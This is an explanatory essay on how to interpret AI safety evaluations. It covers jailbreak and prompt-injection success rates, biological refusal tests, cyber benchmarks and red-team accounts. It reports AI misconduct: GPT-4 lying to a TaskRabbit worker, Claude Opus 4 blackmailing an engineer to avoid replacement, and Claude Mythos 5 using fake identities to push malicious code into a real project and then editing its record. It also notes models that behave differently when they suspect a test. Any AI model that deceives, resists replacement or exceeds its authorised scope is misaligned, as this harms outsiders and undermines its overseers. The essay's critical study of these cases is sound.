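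A hypothetical example shows how much such a choice can distort a comparison. Suppose attackers write 1,000 prompts, and an old model and a new one each comply with 100 of them, including 20 that work on both. The two models are equally robust, since each refuses 90 per cent of the prompts. If the developer builds a benchmark from the 100 prompts that worked on the old model, the old model scores 0 per cent and the new one 80 per cent. A benchmark built from the prompts that worked on the new model would reverse the scores.

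OpenAI's set cannot be as lopsided as this, because Sol still refused 59 per cent of the requests, but it is biased in the same direction by an unknown amount. The failure rates of 8.5 per cent for Astra and 41 per cent for Sol are good evidence that Astra withstands most attacks aimed at its predecessors, but they do not show that its failure rate against attackers who prepare for Astra is about a fifth of Sol's.

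Training could inflate Astra's score too, if the model had practised on similar attacks. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts in each set from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data. If the 91.5 per cent comes from such a set, Astra refused at least 83 per cent of the unfamiliar half, which would be the rate if every failure fell there. So practice on familiar attackers cannot explain most of the score. But the unfamiliar attacker was also trying to beat earlier models, so this check does not remove the bias against Sol.

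The main safety benchmark in OpenAI's cards has a similar bias, because the company built it around conversations that its existing models handled badly. A new model will tend to score higher than the models whose failures were used to build the benchmark, even if it is no better overall. The benchmark can still show a decline. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for an updated Sol, reports lower scores than the model it replaced for gore (0.765, down from 0.827) and sexual content (0.914, down from 0.970).

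Some of these sets are probably small. The August card has extremism scores of 0.943, 0.925 and 0.906 for various models, which match 50, 49 and 48 conversations out of 53. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the old model's 0.943 and the new one's 0.906, a drop of two conversations if the set has 53.

A significant drop on hard prompts may not appear in ordinary use. On simulated conversations about self-harm, the updated Sol scored 0.901, down from its predecessor's 0.967. OpenAI did not see more undesirable responses about self-harm when it tested the model with real users, and said it would investigate the disparity. The simulated users were adversarial and may have exposed a weakness that real users rarely trigger. Alternatively, the online experiment may have been too small or insensitive to detect an increase in undesirable responses.

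### Astra's two scores on dangerous biology

SecureBio ran its own test of Astra's biological safeguards. With the safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3 per cent of the benign ones. That refusal rate looks much worse than OpenAI's 0.998 on severe requests.

The test, BioTIER, has 542 prompts written by 15 specialists with doctorate-level expertise. SecureBio says models should refuse 249 of them for all users, because they concern the most dangerous information, and should answer another 149, on dual-use research, only for verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless. If SecureBio ran the full set, Astra failed to refuse about 68 of the 398 prompts in the two restricted groups.

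Dual-use prompts alone do not explain the gap. At OpenAI's own rates of 0.998 for severe and 0.970 for dual-use requests, a set with SecureBio's proportions would produce a score of nearly 99 per cent. The two organisations may, however, disagree about which prompts are acceptable to answer. In the extreme case, all 68 failures were dual-use prompts that OpenAI considers acceptable. Astra would then have refused every one of the most dangerous prompts and 54 per cent of the dual-use ones. OpenAI's summary does not split the 82.9 per cent between the two groups, although a failure in the most dangerous group would be much more worrying.

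The grading rules also differ. SecureBio counts a response as a refusal if the system blocks it or if a jury of models judges that it does not substantively answer the question. OpenAI counts any response that stays within its policy as safe. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details could therefore count as safe under OpenAI's rule but not as a refusal under SecureBio's. When SecureBio tested Sol, it noted that the responses it did not count as refusals vary widely in risk.

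Another possible cause is the origin of the prompts. OpenAI kept its test prompts out of training, but, like the training data, they come partly from synthetic examples and real traffic. SecureBio's specialists wrote their prompts independently, so they may have covered subjects that OpenAI's training missed. Across the models it tested, SecureBio found "stark topical gaps" in the protections.

The configurations also differ, which makes the gap harder to explain. OpenAI's 0.998 is for the model's own responses, while SecureBio tested the model together with its safeguards, which should add refusals. The version may matter too, because SecureBio tested Astra before its release and developers keep changing their safeguards. During three months of work on BioTIER, SecureBio saw Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rise by almost 30 per cent, with no loss on benign ones, after Google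 added blocks to its API.

Differences in the boundary and the grading rule could explain most of the gap without any serious failure by Astra, but only someone who read the 68 or so responses could confirm this. It is clearer that Astra refuses more restricted requests than Sol did and allows fewer benign ones, because BioTIER and OpenAI's own scores both show this. On BioTIER, refusals of restricted requests rose from 66.2 to 82.9 per cent, and the share of benign requests allowed fell from 99 to 95.3 per cent.

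### One attempt and two hundred

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power *k* gives the chance that all *k* attempts fail. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

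The formula also applies to grader errors. In OpenAI's adaptive jailbreak test, a model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If a grader wrongly marked 1 per cent of safe responses as unsafe, then 63 per cent of runs of 100 attempts would fail even for a model that never gave unsafe help. OpenAI therefore expects results to vary more at high budgets, and in August it called its jailbreak results "directional rather than definitive".

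The prompt injection results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 allow a check of the formula against a real attacker. In prompt injection, someone hides a malicious instruction in a web page, email or file that an AI agent will process for its user. Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan that refines its attacks as it goes, and recorded whether at least one of 200 attempts succeeded for each goal. The table compares these results with the formula's predictions from the one-attempt rate. "Extended thinking" means that the model reasons at length before it acts.

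| Test of Sonnet 4.6 | One attempt | Formula for 200 attempts | Observed after 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, extended thinking, no safeguards | 12.0% | over 99.9% | 42.9% |
| Computer use, extended thinking, safeguards | 8.0% | over 99.9% | 50.0% |
| Computer use, standard thinking, no safeguards | 14.4% | over 99.9% | 64.3% |
| Computer use, standard thinking, safeguards | 8.6% | over 99.9% | 50.0% |
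| Coding, standard thinking, no safeguards | 0.1% | about 18% | 7.5% |
| Coding, standard thinking, safeguards | 0.04% | about 8% | 5.0% |

The formula overestimates every result, and by a large margin for computer use. If each attempt independently had a 12 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would exceed 42.9 per cent by the fifth attempt.

The attempts are not independent, because some goals are much easier to achieve than others. Suppose attempts succeed 28 per cent of the time on six of 14 goals and never on the other eight. The average success rate per attempt is 12 per cent, as in the first row of the table. After 200 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly achieved all six vulnerable goals, or 42.9 per cent of the total, and more attempts of the same kind would not raise that share. When the chance of success varies between goals, the average share achieved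 after *k* attempts is never higher than the formula gives for the average chance, and it is usually lower.

This only partly helps the defender. A 12 per cent average would not show that a persistent attacker is almost certain to achieve some goals, and an attacker who can choose between goals will choose one of those.

Gray Swan's separate benchmark shows the same pattern for Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. The formula predicts 38 per cent for ten attempts, which is close, and 99 per cent for 100, which is far too high. By then the attacker has already succeeded against the easy targets and is mostly repeating failed attacks on the hard ones.

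### Fourteen goals

The number 14 in the example above is inferred from the success rates, because the computer-use section of the Sonnet 4.6 card does not state how many goals there were. Its table gives 16 success rates for 200 attempts across four models, and all are multiples of one-fourteenth. Sonnet 4.6's rates of 42.9, 50.0 and 64.3 per cent correspond to six, seven and nine goals out of 14. A set of 28 goals would fit only if all 16 counts happened to be even. The same reasoning gives 40 goals for the coding test.

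With 14 goals, each goal changes the success rate by about seven percentage points. In the table, the rate with extended thinking rises from 42.9 to 50.0 per cent when the safeguards are switched on, but this is a difference of one goal and could easily be chance. The one-attempt rate must be an average over many attempts, because a single try at each of 14 goals could not produce 12.0 per cent. It fell from 12.0 to 8.0 per cent with the safeguards on, so they seem to have made individual attacks less likely to succeed without protecting more of the goals from a persistent attacker. In the earlier Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic reported a similar rise for Sonnet 4.5 with safeguards on, from 85.7 to 92.9 per cent, which is also one goal out of 14.

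Treating the 14 goals as a random sample of possible goals gives a 95 per cent interval of about 27 to 73 per cent for seven out of 14. Comparisons between models are also uncertain. With extended thinking and no safeguards, the attacker achieved six goals against Sonnet 4.6 and 11 against Opus 4.6. If the two results came from separate samples, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. The one-attempt rates, which are lower for Sonnet in all four conditions, also support Anthropic's conclusion that Sonnet 4.6 is the more robust model in this setting.

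### The model alone and the model with safeguards

In the Claude Code test, Sonnet 4.6 refused 79 per cent of malicious prompts by itself. It refused 99 per cent once Anthropic added instructions to the system prompt (the standing text a model receives before the user's request) and a reminder to consider whether each file it reads is malicious. Its success rate on the legitimate prompts also rose, from 89 to 92 per cent. The higher figures apply to Claude Code as Anthropic ships it, but not to other developers' products that use the same model without those instructions.

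The same gap exists between Anthropic's consumer product, claude.ai, and its API. In tests of crisis conversations, Anthropic's experts found that Sonnet 4.6 sometimes delayed or left out referrals to helplines. A revised system prompt on claude.ai appears to have reduced these failures to about the previous model's level, but Anthropic does not apply that prompt to the API and advises developers to adopt similar wording. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai because of the safety instructions there.

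A card that reports only the attack success rate with safeguards on does not show how much of the protection comes from the model. Anthropic published three success rates for attacks on Opus 4.5 in a web browser: 8.0 per cent for the model alone, 7.6 per cent with its old safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. The first two rates show that the old safeguards added almost no protection against this attacker.

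Attack rates also don't measure the drawbacks of safeguards, such as false alarms. In browser tests of Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded in 0.77 per cent of 389 scenarios with the updated safeguards, compared with 0.26 per cent with the previous ones. That is three scenarios instead of one, so the difference may be due to chance. But according to Anthropic, the updated safeguards also raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real traffic, which is a large gain for users.

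Outsiders often see only the combined refusals of a model and its filters. In one case in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, 60 per cent of tasks ended in a refusal, but a filter had blocked two-thirds of those before the model could respond. A researcher who attributed all the refusals to the model would have counted three times as many as it made.

Multiplying the failure rates of separate layers gives the combined failure rate only if the layers fail independently. Suppose 8.5 per cent of jailbreaks succeed against a model and a classifier misses 10 per cent of harmful responses. If the failures are independent, 0.85 per cent of attacks get through both layers, but up to 8.5 per cent could get through if the classifier misses the kinds of response that the jailbreaks produce. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are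 less likely to fail together. Measuring how well this works requires testing attacks against the whole system.

### Old attacks against new defences

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. Static tests tend to overstate how well a defence works, because the developer may have trained the model on similar attacks or patched the weaknesses they exploit, while a real attacker would look for other weaknesses. As Samadi recounts, Google DeepMind's 2025 report on indirect prompt injection makes this point by comparing attacks reused unchanged from elsewhere with attacks tailored to the particular defence.

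OpenAI's tests of Astra's full safeguards fit this account. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer produced a working exploit on the benchmark it used. OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that drew out help with developing exploits, and it then added protections against them. Four outside red-teaming firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria. A card with only the results for old jailbreaks would have made the same safeguards look stronger.

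Even an adaptive test shows only how a defence holds up against one attacker. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic reported that the Shade attacker never succeeded in the computer-use test when the model used extended thinking, even with 200 attempts at each goal and no safeguards. Anthropic considered the test saturated and worked with Gray Swan on a stronger version of the attacker. The original result reflected the attacker's limits, because the stronger version succeeded against the same model when Anthropic ran it for the Opus 4.6 card. Without safeguards, it succeeded on 28 per cent of single attempts and achieved 78.6 per cent of the goals within 200 attempts. With safeguards, it achieved 64.3 per cent of the goals within 200 attempts, compared with zero for the original attacker.

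That history is a reason for caution about newer attack success rates of zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. This is strong evidence of progress against Anthropic's current attacker, but calling browser-based prompt injection "solved" would require evidence about attackers that nobody has built yet.

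Static tests remain useful for comparing models under equal conditions, provided that the attacks were not chosen to beat one of them. Gray Swan tested Astra and Sol with 1,810 attacks from competitions held up to April 2026, before either model was released. OpenAI reports estimated success rates of 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for Sol with 15 attempts per scenario. This comparison is fairer than that of 91.5 with 59 per cent, because the attackers could not have prepared for the released Sol. The Decoder gives a 15-attempt rate of 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 on a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. These rates would support ranking Opus 5 above Astra only if Gray Swan used the same attacks on both models and both had comparable safeguards.

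Adaptive tests can also make a system look weaker than it is in use. The stronger version of Shade was optimised against Claude, and it worked in simplified scenarios where the model could always come across the planted instruction. Anthropic expects attacks to succeed less often in real use.

### From an attack rate to residual risk

An attack success rate supplies only one of the four quantities in a rough estimate of the harm to expect:

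expected harm = *N* × *q* × *c* × *h*.

Here *N* is the number of people who attack the system, and *q* is the chance that a given attacker eventually succeeds, given how long they persist. *c* is the share of those successes that give the attacker something they could not have got elsewhere, and *h* is the average harm from such a success. If real attackers resembled Gray Swan's and stopped after 15 attempts, Gray Swan's figures for Astra and Sol would imply that *q* fell by about two-thirds. Expected harm would fall by the same proportion only if the other three quantities stayed the same, but a more capable model may attract more attackers, and each success may do more damage.

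For prompt injection, *N* and *q* are hard to pin down because one attack can reach many victims. Anthropic points out that a malicious instruction on a public web page can affect any agent that reads the page. Even a success rate well below 1 per cent could therefore produce many victims. The harm to each depends on what the agent can do. Hijacking an agent that can read private files and send messages can do much more harm than hijacking one that can only summarise a page.

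For biological weapons, a single success may achieve little. OpenAI believes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, and relies on refusals, blocks and account bans to make that difficult. Suppose an attacker needs answers to five questions and the safeguards let through 17.1 per cent of such questions, as in SecureBio's test. If the outcomes were independent and the attacker asked each question once, the chance of getting all five answers would be about 1 in 7,000 (0.171⁵). But an attacker whose questions all fall within one of the topical gaps that SecureBio found could get every answer. The attacker can also rephrase a question after a refusal, although each new attempt increases the chance of a ban.

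OpenAI warns that an attacker could cause harm by combining steps that are each permissible, across different sessions and accounts. A refusal rate for single requests does not measure this risk, because the model may correctly answer every request and still contribute to an attack.

The factor *c* depends on other companies' models. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) in SecureBio's test refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. SecureBio estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones in capability, and concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive alternatives are freely available. This argument is strongest for help that open models can already give. For anything that only the newest closed models can do, safeguards still delay attackers by a few months,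 which defenders can use to prepare.

Harm per success is the hardest quantity to estimate from a system card. A grader records that a response broke the policy, but a vague answer and a complete working method may each count as one failure. For cyber attacks, OpenAI considers scenarios such as a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. The Astra card gives no probability for any of them. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient based on a fuller internal report, which it has not published because some details could help attackers.

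## Red-team accounts and expert judgement

A benchmark counts outcomes chosen in advance. In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers, or put a model in an awkward situation, to search for failures that nobody has listed yet. This often produces a transcript of an episode and an expert's opinion of how much the episode matters. The transcript can show what the model did, while the expert judges things it cannot show, such as whether malicious code would have worked or whether a real victim would have fallen for a message. To weigh that opinion, a reader needs to know who gave it, what they saw and whether anyone disagreed.

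### What one episode proves

A single episode in which a model does something proves that the behaviour is possible under the conditions of that run, and so refutes the claim that the model never does it. It does not show how often the behaviour occurs, which might be in half of all similar runs or in one in a million.

The best-known early example is in OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, was testing whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. In one task, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked them to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites). The worker asked, apparently in jest, whether it was a robot. The testers had told the model to reason aloud, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse.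 It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

ARC later explained that GPT-4 could not browse the web by itself, so a researcher carried out its steps and prompted it along the way. Popular accounts instead say that an AI hired a human and lied to him entirely on its own initiative. The GPT-4 system card also reports that ARC found the model ineffective at replicating on its own. The episode shows that GPT-4 could produce a lie that suited the situation when the truth would have obstructed a task. It does not show how often the model would do so or that it could have run the scheme alone. Three years later, in June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, introduced a benchmark for something similar. RealityTest measures, in five languages, whether AI systems disclose their identity when users ask.

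Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 did include a rate, but retellings dropped the conditions behind it. The model played an assistant at an invented company, with instructions to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Emails implied that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of runs, even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing its values. Anthropic had built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement, and noted that it otherwise preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Without those conditions, 84 per cent sounds like the rate at which Claude would blackmail anyone who tried to switch it off.

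In a forum exchange after the release, one reader complained that a widely reprinted story was based on a few lines of the card, too few to assess any risk. Stein-Perlman, who had criticised how companies report their capability tests, replied that Anthropic presumably hadn't expected the attention, and that the company had said its case for release did not depend on these tests.

In June 2025, Anthropic's fuller study, *Agentic Misalignment*, tested 16 models from several developers in a similar scenario. Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, so the behaviour was not unique to Claude. Opus 4's rate also rose by 12 points when the set-up changed. Anthropic repeated the study in the summer of 2026 with models from six developers, and describes the results as what it finds when it actively looks for such failures under controlled conditions.

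### Searches that found nothing

The strength of a negative result depends on the search behind it. When the four outside firms found no qualifying jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's criteria for what qualified mattered as much as the firms' effort. A rule that counts only complete working exploits, or only methods that work on every forbidden request, would exclude a jailbreak that yields one dangerous answer. Access also matters, because a team that can switch off one safeguard at a time can learn which layer stopped an attack, while a team with an ordinary account may be banned partway through testing.

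The effect of time is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a team needs *T* hours on average to find a particular jailbreak and is equally likely to hit on it in any hour of searching. The chance that it finds nothing in *t* hours is

e^(−*t*/*T*).

If a jailbreak takes ten hours to find on average, a two-hour search will miss it 82 per cent of the time and a forty-hour search 2 per cent of the time. Search times of this order are realistic for recent models. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI's red team had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025, but that the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models. Failing to find one in an afternoon would therefore have been strong evidence that an earlier model had none, but only weak evidence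 of this for a later one.

The four firms' failed searches are not independent evidence if the teams tried the same techniques. If the firms worked after OpenAI had patched the jailbreaks its own automated searches had found, their result describes the patched system. If they worked before the patches, they missed jailbreaks that the automated searches found.

Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage. OpenAI reports that Apollo had three days with a near-final version, and for two of them had high-throughput access and could read the model's reasoning. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because the time was short and Astra's output so often included remarks that it was being tested.

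### Nine runs out of 43

An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows how an account can lead to a measurement. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an AI agent to break into, and ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the most serious run, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The model used several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, and after someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

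The project had nothing to do with the test. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) explains that the agent had found a repository whose name matched a keyword from the exercise. From there it reached another developer, and the domain of that person's email address also appeared in the agent's network records. The agent kept at this for 34 hours, planning to compromise that developer's software and wait for an automatic update to carry the code into the range.

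AISI had set up the test in ways that made such behaviour easier. It had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. The instructions did not prohibit using the internet against outsiders or deceiving people. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. That can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent went outside the rules even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

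AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News rightly calls this comparison "a count, not a rate", because nobody had established that the two models faced matching conditions. Most of the actions belonged to one campaign, which another reviewer might have counted as ten actions or thirty.

Runs are a better unit to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the behaviour in nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5 (21 per cent), and AISI's report gives one of 35 for Sol. But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them, so a single early failure may have contributed to several of the nine. An episode like this can support AISI's conclusion that the behaviour was "possible, sustained,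 and new". AISI said that it could not yet tell how likely the behaviour was elsewhere.

### Replaying the attack

AISI and Anthropic each published a follow-up analysis on October 23, 2026. Anthropic restarted the task from a point partway through the transcript of the attack. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of these replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. This shows that the attack was not a rare outcome for Mythos 5 in those circumstances, and that the other models mostly responded to them differently. The 83 per cent does not correct the 21 per cent figure, because the replays started from circumstances that had already led to an attack once.

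*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the AISI study, examined why the model attacked. During the incident, Mythos 5 had written that the people it was targeting were simulated. If it had good reason to think so, the failure would be more a factual mistake than a disregard for people. The researchers tested this by changing what the model knew. In long tasks, an agent periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with another AI system inventing the responses to its actions, or stopped and asked it whether an attack would be harmful and out of scope.

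With about four additions to the model's own summary, more than half of Mythos 5's responses described an attack as harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample when left to continue. Attacks became much less frequent only when the summary also had a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the 95 per cent interval for the attack rate runs from about 4 to 30 per cent. Such a ban would also normally come from the developer or user rather than the model's summary.

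These results are strong evidence that an innocent factual mistake doesn't fully explain the model's behavior. More information changed the model's answers but not its actions. Six of the seven models in this experiment showed a similar gap between answers and actions, but when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for just three of them.

Kumari's news report combines the findings into an inaccurate account, in which Mythos 5 in July "continued despite recognising that its actions could harm a real person". In July the model had described its targets as simulated. Its admissions of harm came from the later replays, mostly when researchers asked it separately.

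### From one transcript to 100 scenarios

Researchers learn about only one situation from replaying one transcript, however many times they do it. AISI therefore built a wider test from cases of this kind, and OpenAI published early results in the Astra card. In the test, the model works on a difficult hacking challenge after earlier attempts have failed, and finds internet access that seems unintended. Other language models simulate everything it encounters. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the rules explicitly excluded internet access.

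If the runs are treated as independent, the intervals are roughly 9 to 15 per cent and 0.1 to 1.4 per cent, so chance cannot explain the drop. Most of the behaviour depended on a gap in the rules, which matters to anyone who writes instructions for agents. The two remaining runs show that Astra can break an explicit rule of this sort. Astra did not overlook the gap, since it discussed the scope of the task in every run of a subset that AISI examined. It often asked the user for permission (81 per cent), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 per cent), in some cases after recognising that they were automated.

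Järviniemi and colleagues later tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
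| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The two zeros support different conclusions. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it expected the attack to be too difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might well carry it out. Opus 5.5 mostly cited the rules or the harm, though recent Claude models also more often suspect that they are in an alignment test.

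Astra's rate was 12 per cent in the card and 32 per cent here, presumably because the scenarios or the definition of an attack differed, and neither figure is a general attack rate. The comparison with Sol is a more serious discrepancy. OpenAI concludes from its own tests that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but in AISI's scenarios Astra tried to deliver malicious code more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can be correct, since a model may stay within its scope in one family of tests and exceed it in another. Neither set of tests is enough to show that Astra is better than Sol at this in general.

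Astra might also have attacked because it detected that the scenario was simulated. It correctly described its tool results as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, compared with 24 per cent for Sol. Even if Astra attacked in all of the other 11 per cent, at least 21 percentage points of its 32 per cent attack rate must come from runs in which it called the results fabricated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly detects a simulation, the test has little bearing on real use.

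In the July incident, Mythos 5 called its targets simulated when they were real people, so a model's statement that nothing is real does not guarantee that its actions are harmless. Evaluators can also cause this mistake. In separate incidents that Anthropic reviewed, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. That seems right for deciding what to investigate and guard against, but it doesn't justify using the rate of bad behaviour in simulations to forecast the rate in real use. They excluded Astra from their replay experiments because it detected the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

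### The argument over anecdotes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI, 2025) argues that the study of AI misbehaviour relies too much on striking stories. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. In one memorable anecdote from the ape research, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", which admirers took for an invented compound word. She may equally have been signing about the water and then about the bird. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed video of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of the signs followed prompts from the teachers.

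Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in work on scheming, which they say relies too much on anecdote, has too little theory, and too readily attributes human traits to the system. The GPT-4 story fits this criticism closely, including the fact that a researcher was prompting the model. The remedy is ordinary experimental practice, which means stating a hypothesis beforehand and including a control condition in which the behaviour should disappear if the hypothesis is right.

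Red-teaming is usually defended on the grounds that researchers have to find a rare and severe failure before they can count it. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 conversations. A random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no example, yet a service with a million conversations a day would produce about 100 every day. A deliberate search can find the behaviour and describe it precisely enough for others to test for it. Events similar to a contrived scenario can also happen later in real use. Anthropic cites an autonomous agent that, outside any test, published an attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, to coerce him into accepting code he had rejected. The agent tried to pressure him by damaging his reputation, though it did not use blackmail as in the Opus 4 scenario.

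This reply justifies the search but not treating its results as frequencies. The number of published accounts is an especially poor measure of frequency because it depends on how readily companies disclose them. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI released six more accounts of misbehaviour, along with a new policy for disclosing such cases faster, and warned that the accounts do not reflect how often misalignment occurs. If the number of reports rises next year, the cause could be worse models or only better reporting.

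The July investigation meets much of the criticism because it includes comparison models, controlled changes to what the model knew, and a test across many scenarios. The criticism still applies to its claim that Mythos 5 "likely engages" in motivated reasoning, that is, reasoning bent towards a convenient conclusion. The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument they judged clearly invalid. One was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for Claude, although human programmers who use Claude have such files too. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model, and every invalid argument the researchers saw favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. But the target was real, so sound evidence was available only to a model arguing that it was real. Some of the one-sidedness would therefore appear without any motive. A fairer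 test would include cases in which the target is simulated and believing so would stop the model from finishing its task. A model with a bias towards completing tasks should then produce bad arguments that the target is real.

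## Cyber challenges and the claim that a model can attack real systems

The July incident at AISI began as a routine test of how well models break into simulated networks. Developers and outside evaluators use such tests to support claims about whether a model could attack real systems. A real attacker has to choose a target, find a flaw in it, build an exploit (a working attack that uses the flaw), and move from the first machine to something valuable. Most attackers also need to stay unnoticed and keep their access long enough to profit from it. No test covers all of these steps. The table lists the main kinds of test, starting with the least realistic.

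| Kind of test | What the model does | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag task | Recovers a hidden piece of text from a small system, usually one built as a puzzle | Defenders, stealth, and any doubt about whether a flaw exists |
| Exploit benchmark | Turns a known flaw in real software into a working attack | Discovery of the flaw, defenders, and many of the protections around the software |
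| Cyber range | Works through a simulated network towards a set goal | Usually active defenders and any penalty for setting off alarms; always real victims |
| Supervised attack on current software | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in products that people use | The route to a victim, defenders, lasting access, and consequences |

### From puzzles to networks

Capture-the-flag tasks were a standard measure until models became too good at them. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By the time of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI had retired its internal set as saturated. A high score shows that a model has some of the skills an attacker needs, but these tasks are known to have solutions, and a real attacker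 may spend weeks on a system without finding a way in.

The capture-the-flag format is still useful when the challenges are harder. OpenAI's new Sandbox Bench has 22 such challenges, based on software like that in its internal systems. All but one of the flaws they involve were previously unknown. Astra solved 10 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

Exploit benchmarks use real software, but the model does not have to find the flaws itself. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It has five attempts at each flaw, and gets full credit if any of them makes V8 run code chosen by the attacker. Astra scored 100 per cent, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried.

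OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated this score, partly because of a transcript in which Astra failed to produce a working exploit for the 2023 flaw it was given, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that to take control. ExploitGym, a larger benchmark with 869 challenges, would not count such a success, because a second model checks that each exploit uses the intended flaw. Whether it should count depends on the claim being made. Recalling an old flaw is evidence that the model can break into software that nobody has updated, since a real attacker can use whichever flaw works, but not that it can build an exploit for an unfamiliar flaw.

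Both benchmarks also supply source code, which the makers of much commercial software keep secret. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can figure out how a program works without its source code. Within four attempts, Astra solved 99.2 per cent of the 262 challenges and Sol solved 68.7 per cent. The challenges are variants of only 19 programs, so they provide less evidence than 262 unrelated ones would.

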